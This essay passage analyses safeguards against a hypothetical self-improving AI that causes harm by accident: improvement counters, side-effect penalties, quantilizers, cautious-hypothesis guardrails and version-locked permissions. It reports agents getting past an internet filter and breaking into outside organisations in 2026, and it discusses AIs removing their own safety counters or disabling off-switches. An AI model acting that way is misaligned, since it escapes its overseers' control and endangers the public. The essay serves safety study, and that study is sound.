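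If Pressman is right, AI systems' models of themselves could converge too. Different agents already make similar forecasts of their own speed, as if they all based them on the same typical AI. If systems from different companies learn the same picture of what an AI can do, they may all underestimate themselves in the same way when their abilities jump.

Even if only a small share of possible self-improving systems would destroy the world by accident, that is reassuring only if people build few systems or very similar ones. Suppose companies build 1,000 such systems, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being an accidental destroyer. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one of them is a destroyer is 63%. If they are so alike that either all of them have the fault or none do, the chance is only 0.1%, and testing any one system might reveal the fault in all of them.

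Pressman's qualification about goals matters less here than in most discussions of AI risk, because the accidental scenario starts from a harmless aim. If trained models often turn out to have harmful aims, disaster may be more likely overall, but systems that would destroy the world by accident will be rarer.

### Which comes first, reach or self-improvement?

The scenario also requires an AI to begin improving itself before it can destroy the world. There is an evolutionary argument that the order could be the reverse. Humans may be close to the least intelligent species that could have built a technological civilisation, because the first species intelligent enough to build one would have done so. More capable AI is presumably harder to make, so the first AI that could destroy the world might likewise be only just able to do so. If it couldn't yet improve itself, there would be no sudden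 jump, and the disaster would resemble the one caused by a weak program in charge of a power grid.

The usual reply is that destroying the world is harder than AI research. An AI as capable as a good researcher could make itself somewhat smarter, but no good researcher knows how to wipe out humanity single-handedly. The AI would therefore start improving itself before it could destroy the world, and would gain that ability as it improved.

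Human developers can also skip the stage where an AI is only just able to destroy the world, without any self-improvement. Training a model only 1% larger than the last would waste most of the computing power, so developers tend to make each new model much larger. The first one able to destroy the world could therefore be far more powerful than it would need to be, with beliefs about its own abilities learned from text about much weaker systems.

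AI already does much of the work of improving AI, though people still direct it, and AI agents have broken into real organisations. Neither ability is close to what the scenario requires, and events so far don't settle which will reach that level first.

The destruction threshold also depends on equipment, though the reply treats it as a fixed level of intelligence. The marine system needed an automated laboratory and a drain that led to the sea. Each time people connect an AI to another laboratory or control system, it may need less ability to do enormous harm, while the ability needed to foresee that harm stays the same or rises. In the first toy model, halving the destruction threshold raises the ratio of the foresight threshold to the destruction threshold from 1.5 to 3, which makes the window about 2.7 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. A system could then enter the window without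 improving, because someone had connected it to a new machine.

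## What could make a system notice its growth in time?

Whether a system gets through that window safely depends partly on what its developers set up beforehand. The marine institute's accident would not have happened if something had stopped the system before it released its 999th microbe. Researchers have proposed several safeguards that might do this, though most of them were thinking about AIs with badly specified aims.

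### Controlled ascent

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that starts improving unexpectedly fast slows down and consults its programmers. A hard takeoff becomes possible once the AI has enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting its code, whether or not the programmers have done enough work on its values. Slowing down would give them time to do more of that work. It would also give the AI time to update an outdated model of itself, though this was not the proposal's purpose.

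The simplest safeguard is a counter of self-improvements. Suppose a program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, such as a better setting or a new rule of thumb. Once it has made 50,000 since a programmer last approved its state, it stops trying to improve itself and alerts a programmer. If the total still reaches 51,000, it saves its work and shuts down. The program checks the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

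Yudkowsky concedes that the counter would miss a takeoff made up of a few large improvements, and the marine system could easily be such a case. If it became a million times as strong in steps of 2%, it made only about 700 improvements, fewer than Yudkowsky's program makes in a normal day.

A better trigger would measure ability. If the system had to stop whenever its ability had doubled since the last approval, it would stop after about 35 steps, or 12 seconds. Large gains are also much easier to confirm than small ones. About 80 trials of each version are enough to tell a 40% success rate from a 20% one, compared with the 39,000 needed to confirm a gain of one point. But the test would have to include biology, because a test of programming alone might not detect that the system's microbes had become hardier.

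A more advanced AI might find the counter in its own code, mistake it for a bug and remove it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted such an AI to believe that too much improvement without outside guidance could ruin its aims, so that it would have its own reason to stop. In his example, the AI normally values further growth at +1,000, but the value falls to −100 at 50,000 unreviewed improvements and to −10,000 at 51,000. He also hoped that an inventive AI would look for improvements that had built up unnoticed in obscure parts of itself and report them. This would directly correct an outdated self-model, if the AI recognised the changes as improvements.

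Yudkowsky wasn't very worried that an AI might misjudge its own intelligence. He thought it would be about as likely to guess too low as too high, and that its errors would shrink as it got smarter. If so, an instruction to "wait and be sure" should leave a margin larger than any likely error. Today's language models don't fit the first assumption well, since their errors about their own success mostly go in one direction. The advice to wait is still good, because it doesn't depend on how large the error is. Yudkowsky also points out that a system that is improving all the time loses little by waiting.

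### Penalties on side effects

Another approach is to make drastic actions expensive for the system. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the observation that a large side effect usually interferes with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, is a problem for every goal that requires a clean factory floor. They therefore give the system some extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. They call this attainable utility preservation:

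R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the reward for the real task when the system takes action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the reward the system expects on extra goal i if it takes action a now and then pursues that goal as well as it can. The penalty adds up the differences in Q_i between acting and doing nothing. Dividing by Scale(s), the sum of all the Q_i(s, ∅), turns this total into a share of what the system could have achieved, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

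Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, where an agent could cause a side effect on its way to the goal, such as trapping a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. An ordinary learning agent caused the side effect in three of the five. An agent using the full version of the method avoided it in all five, although the extra goals were random and nobody had told the agent what counted as a side effect. As few as five random goals were enough. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method also scales to complex environments.

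But the penalty can't correct a bad prediction, because it's calculated from what the system expects its actions to do. In the grid worlds, the full version planned with a perfect model of what its actions would do, which the marine system doesn't have. Suppose a surviving microbe would destroy everything the system could achieve on its extra goals, so that Penalty/Scale equals 1. Suppose also that releasing the microbe is worth 0.1 to the system, and that λ is 0.67, as in most of the tests. If the system thinks the microbe has a one in a thousand chance of surviving, it expects a penalty of 0.00067, which is less than 0.1, so it releases the microbe. If it knew that the chance was really 50%, it would expect a penalty of about 0.34 and leave the microbe in the laboratory.

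Slow damage is a further problem. A simpler version of the method, which compares acting with waiting for just one step, failed a test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. The agent could still disable the switch after waiting one step, so disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. With the paper's settings, the penalty was 1 when it should have been 250. The same mistake could happen with a microbe released into a pond. Just after the release, the system could still sterilise the pond, so a one-step comparison would find almost nothing lost, even if the system knew exactly how hardy the microbe was.

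The method's penalty could help with a sudden jump because it also applies when an action makes the system better at its extra goals. Turner and colleagues included such gains so that an agent wouldn't benefit from avoiding shutdown. A self-improvement that made the system far better at everything would therefore incur a large penalty, and the system might decide against it. Turner and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if the system predicted the gain. If the marine system predicted that its new learning procedure would only save computing time, the penalty would be close to zero.

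### Choosing among trusted actions

A quantilizer limits harm even when the system doesn't know what could go wrong. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in the 2016 workshop paper "Quantilizers". According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the system starts from a trusted set of actions, such as the things a person might do, each with a probability. It ranks them by how useful it expects them to be, then picks at random from the best fraction q.

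The limit comes from simple arithmetic. If q is 0.01, the system discards 99% of the trusted set, and each remaining action becomes 100 times as likely as before. In the worst case all the harmful actions are among those that remain, so

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted set

If an action drawn from the trusted set has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten million chance. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an online discussion of the idea, suggests drawing N actions from the trusted set and taking the best, which is easier and almost as good. With N = 100 the limit is the same, because 100 draws are at most 100 times as likely as one draw to include a harmful action.

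This suits the accidental scenario much better than a penalty does, because the limit holds even if the system's ranking is completely wrong. But somebody has to know that the trusted set is safe, and a good record is weak evidence of that. If 998 releases have all been harmless, we can be 95% confident only that the risk per release is below about 0.3%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise a 0.3% risk to 30%. The institute would need about three billion harmless releases to show from the record alone that the risk is below one in a billion.

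New abilities can also make a trusted set unsafe without any change to its description. If the set consists of the designs that the old marine system would have produced, the improved system can only choose among them, which is fairly safe but wastes most of the new ability. Suppose instead that the set consists of instructions such as "design a microbe that absorbs more carbon and release it into the pond", and the system works out the details. After the improvement, the same instruction leads to a different microbe. If this raises the risk of a typical action from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the quantilizer's limit on risk rises to one in ten.

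MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a system makes one choice after another. One reason is that the extra risk can multiply. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and the trusted set would produce that sequence one time in a billion. If the system quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.01, the sequence can become a million times as likely, or one in a thousand. Training a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to one of the researchers behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI, writing in a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

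### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), Yoshua Bengio proposed that an AI should keep track of every hypothesis that fits its data reasonably well, and reject an action if any of them predicts major harm. If the true hypothesis is among them and predicts major harm, the AI will reject the action.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority could overrule the one person who correctly predicts a disaster. It is safer to listen to the most worried member, with some allowance for how plausible each theory is.

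To put this into mathematics, let D be the data, x the proposed action and its circumstances, and τ a theory. The AI finds the cautious theory τ_c, the one for which

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

is largest. The first factor is how plausible the theory is, and the second is how likely it makes the harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one τ_c gives.

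The marine system may not have enough data for the proof to apply, but it can still use the rule. Suppose it considers the same two possibilities as before. Either its old record still applies and the microbe has a 0.1% chance of surviving, or the record no longer applies and the chance is 50%. Survival stands in for harm, and the limit for a release is still 1%.

| Probability that the record no longer applies | Average of the two theories | Decision | Estimate from the cautious theory | Decision |
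|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | Release | 0.1% | Release |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | Release | 0.1% | Release |
| 1% | 0.6% | Release | 50% | Stop |
| 2% | 1.1% | Stop | 50% | Stop |

A system that averages would stop the release only if it saw at least a 1.8% chance that its record no longer applied. With the cautious rule, a chance of about 0.2% is enough. The lower threshold helps because it is much easier to instil a slight suspicion in a system than a good estimate.

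The first row is still a problem. The proof requires the system to give the true theory some probability from the start, and a system that never considers that it might have changed gives that theory none. The basic proof also assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, whereas the marine system's data come from before it rewrote itself. Bengio and colleagues deal separately with data that don't meet this assumption.

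Bengio calls missing hypotheses the really serious danger because they can make an AI confidently wrong, while a false alarm only makes it too careful. They are also hard to find, because a neural network almost never generates a hypothesis it considers nearly impossible. He suggests making the AI search more widely among hypotheses, which it can do without trying anything in the real world. He also wants it to take in all published theories. It should then foresee any harm a person could predict from a plausible published theory, probably including the general danger of a hardy microbe that crowds out plankton.

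*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a later post by Bengio, raises two other problems. A complete theory of the world is too large to calculate with, so the AI might have to use partial explanations, as people do when they think cautiously before doing something risky. It is also unclear how to turn a safety rule in ordinary language into something whose probability an AI can estimate.

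In 2025 this work became part of a larger proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns against building AI that plans and acts on its own across almost all human tasks. The post announcing the paper instead proposes "Scientist AI", a system that is not an agent. There may be little time to develop it. In *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (October 2025), Bengio extrapolated METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and projected that AI would reach human-level planning within five years.

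A guardrail that ran separately from the marine system would not have changed during those four minutes. It could also judge the microbe without relying on the designer's record. But it might not understand a design from a system that had become far more capable than the guardrail, and it would then have to reject whatever it didn't understand.

More recently, Bengio has emphasized honesty, saying in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if developers can train an AI to be honest, they can use that honesty to make it safe. Honesty would help a great deal if an AI had hidden aims. It isn't enough by itself in the accidental scenario, because the marine system is already honest. The system also has to doubt its old estimates, which the earlier proposals were meant to make it do.

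### Stopping between versions

People can also correct the system's estimate of its own abilities by stopping it after each new version and testing that version before letting it continue. A company that hasn't planned such a stop can take days or weeks to arrange one, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows.

According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which had begun nine days earlier. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). OpenAI says in "Path to Astra" (September 2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

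OpenAI acted faster the next time. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" that by 25 September the company had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press (September 2026), in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...", instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer.

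Five days is quick for a decision that stops so much of a company's work, but it is 1,800 times as long as the marine system's jump. With a planned stop, nobody has to notice anything in time, because the system halts automatically and needs permission to continue.

Testing at planned stops can take a long time. If the marine system made its 700 small improvements and each one required a week of tests, the take-off would last more than 13 years. If the institute tested only after each doubling of ability, it would stop 20 times, and the whole process would take less than five months. A company with competitors might accept a delay of five months but would be very unlikely to accept 13 years. With fewer stops, however, the system's self-model could be wrong by a factor of two between tests, so the institute would need a safety margin larger than that.

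The tests also have to be safe. Several of the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 happened during tests, so a test site with an unnoticed connection to the outside world could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The tests would also need to measure what the system can do by accident, not just whether it can complete a task. Tests on microbes can't be rushed, however fast the AI thinks, because a dangerous strain might take ten days to show itself in a sealed tank.

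### If the jump takes seconds

Nobody can respond to an alert in a few seconds. An automatic stop can act in time, but only if the growth comes in small steps. A stop that triggers when ability doubles works well if ability grows 2% per step, but a single hundredfold step could take the system past the danger point before the next check. A quantilizer restricted to the old version's designs would still work, because its limit doesn't depend on speed. It would also work to bar each new version from affecting the outside world until someone has tested it.

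The marine institute could enforce such a rule by granting permissions only to a specific version of the system. If permission to use the pond had expired automatically whenever the system's code, settings or hardware changed, the system could have gone on improving all night, but the 999th microbe would have stayed in the laboratory until morning.

This should be easier than containing a hostile AI, because the marine system isn't trying to hide its growth or escape. It might still disable the lock by mistake, just as Yudkowsky feared an AI might delete the counter, so the lock should run on a separate machine that the system can't edit.

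The lock has to cover every way the system can affect the world, and it would be easy to miss one. The institute might lock the pond but forget the pump schedule that the system shares with other sites. In the morning, the staff would also have to decide whether the new version could use the pond, which would mean judging a microbe that none of them could have designed.
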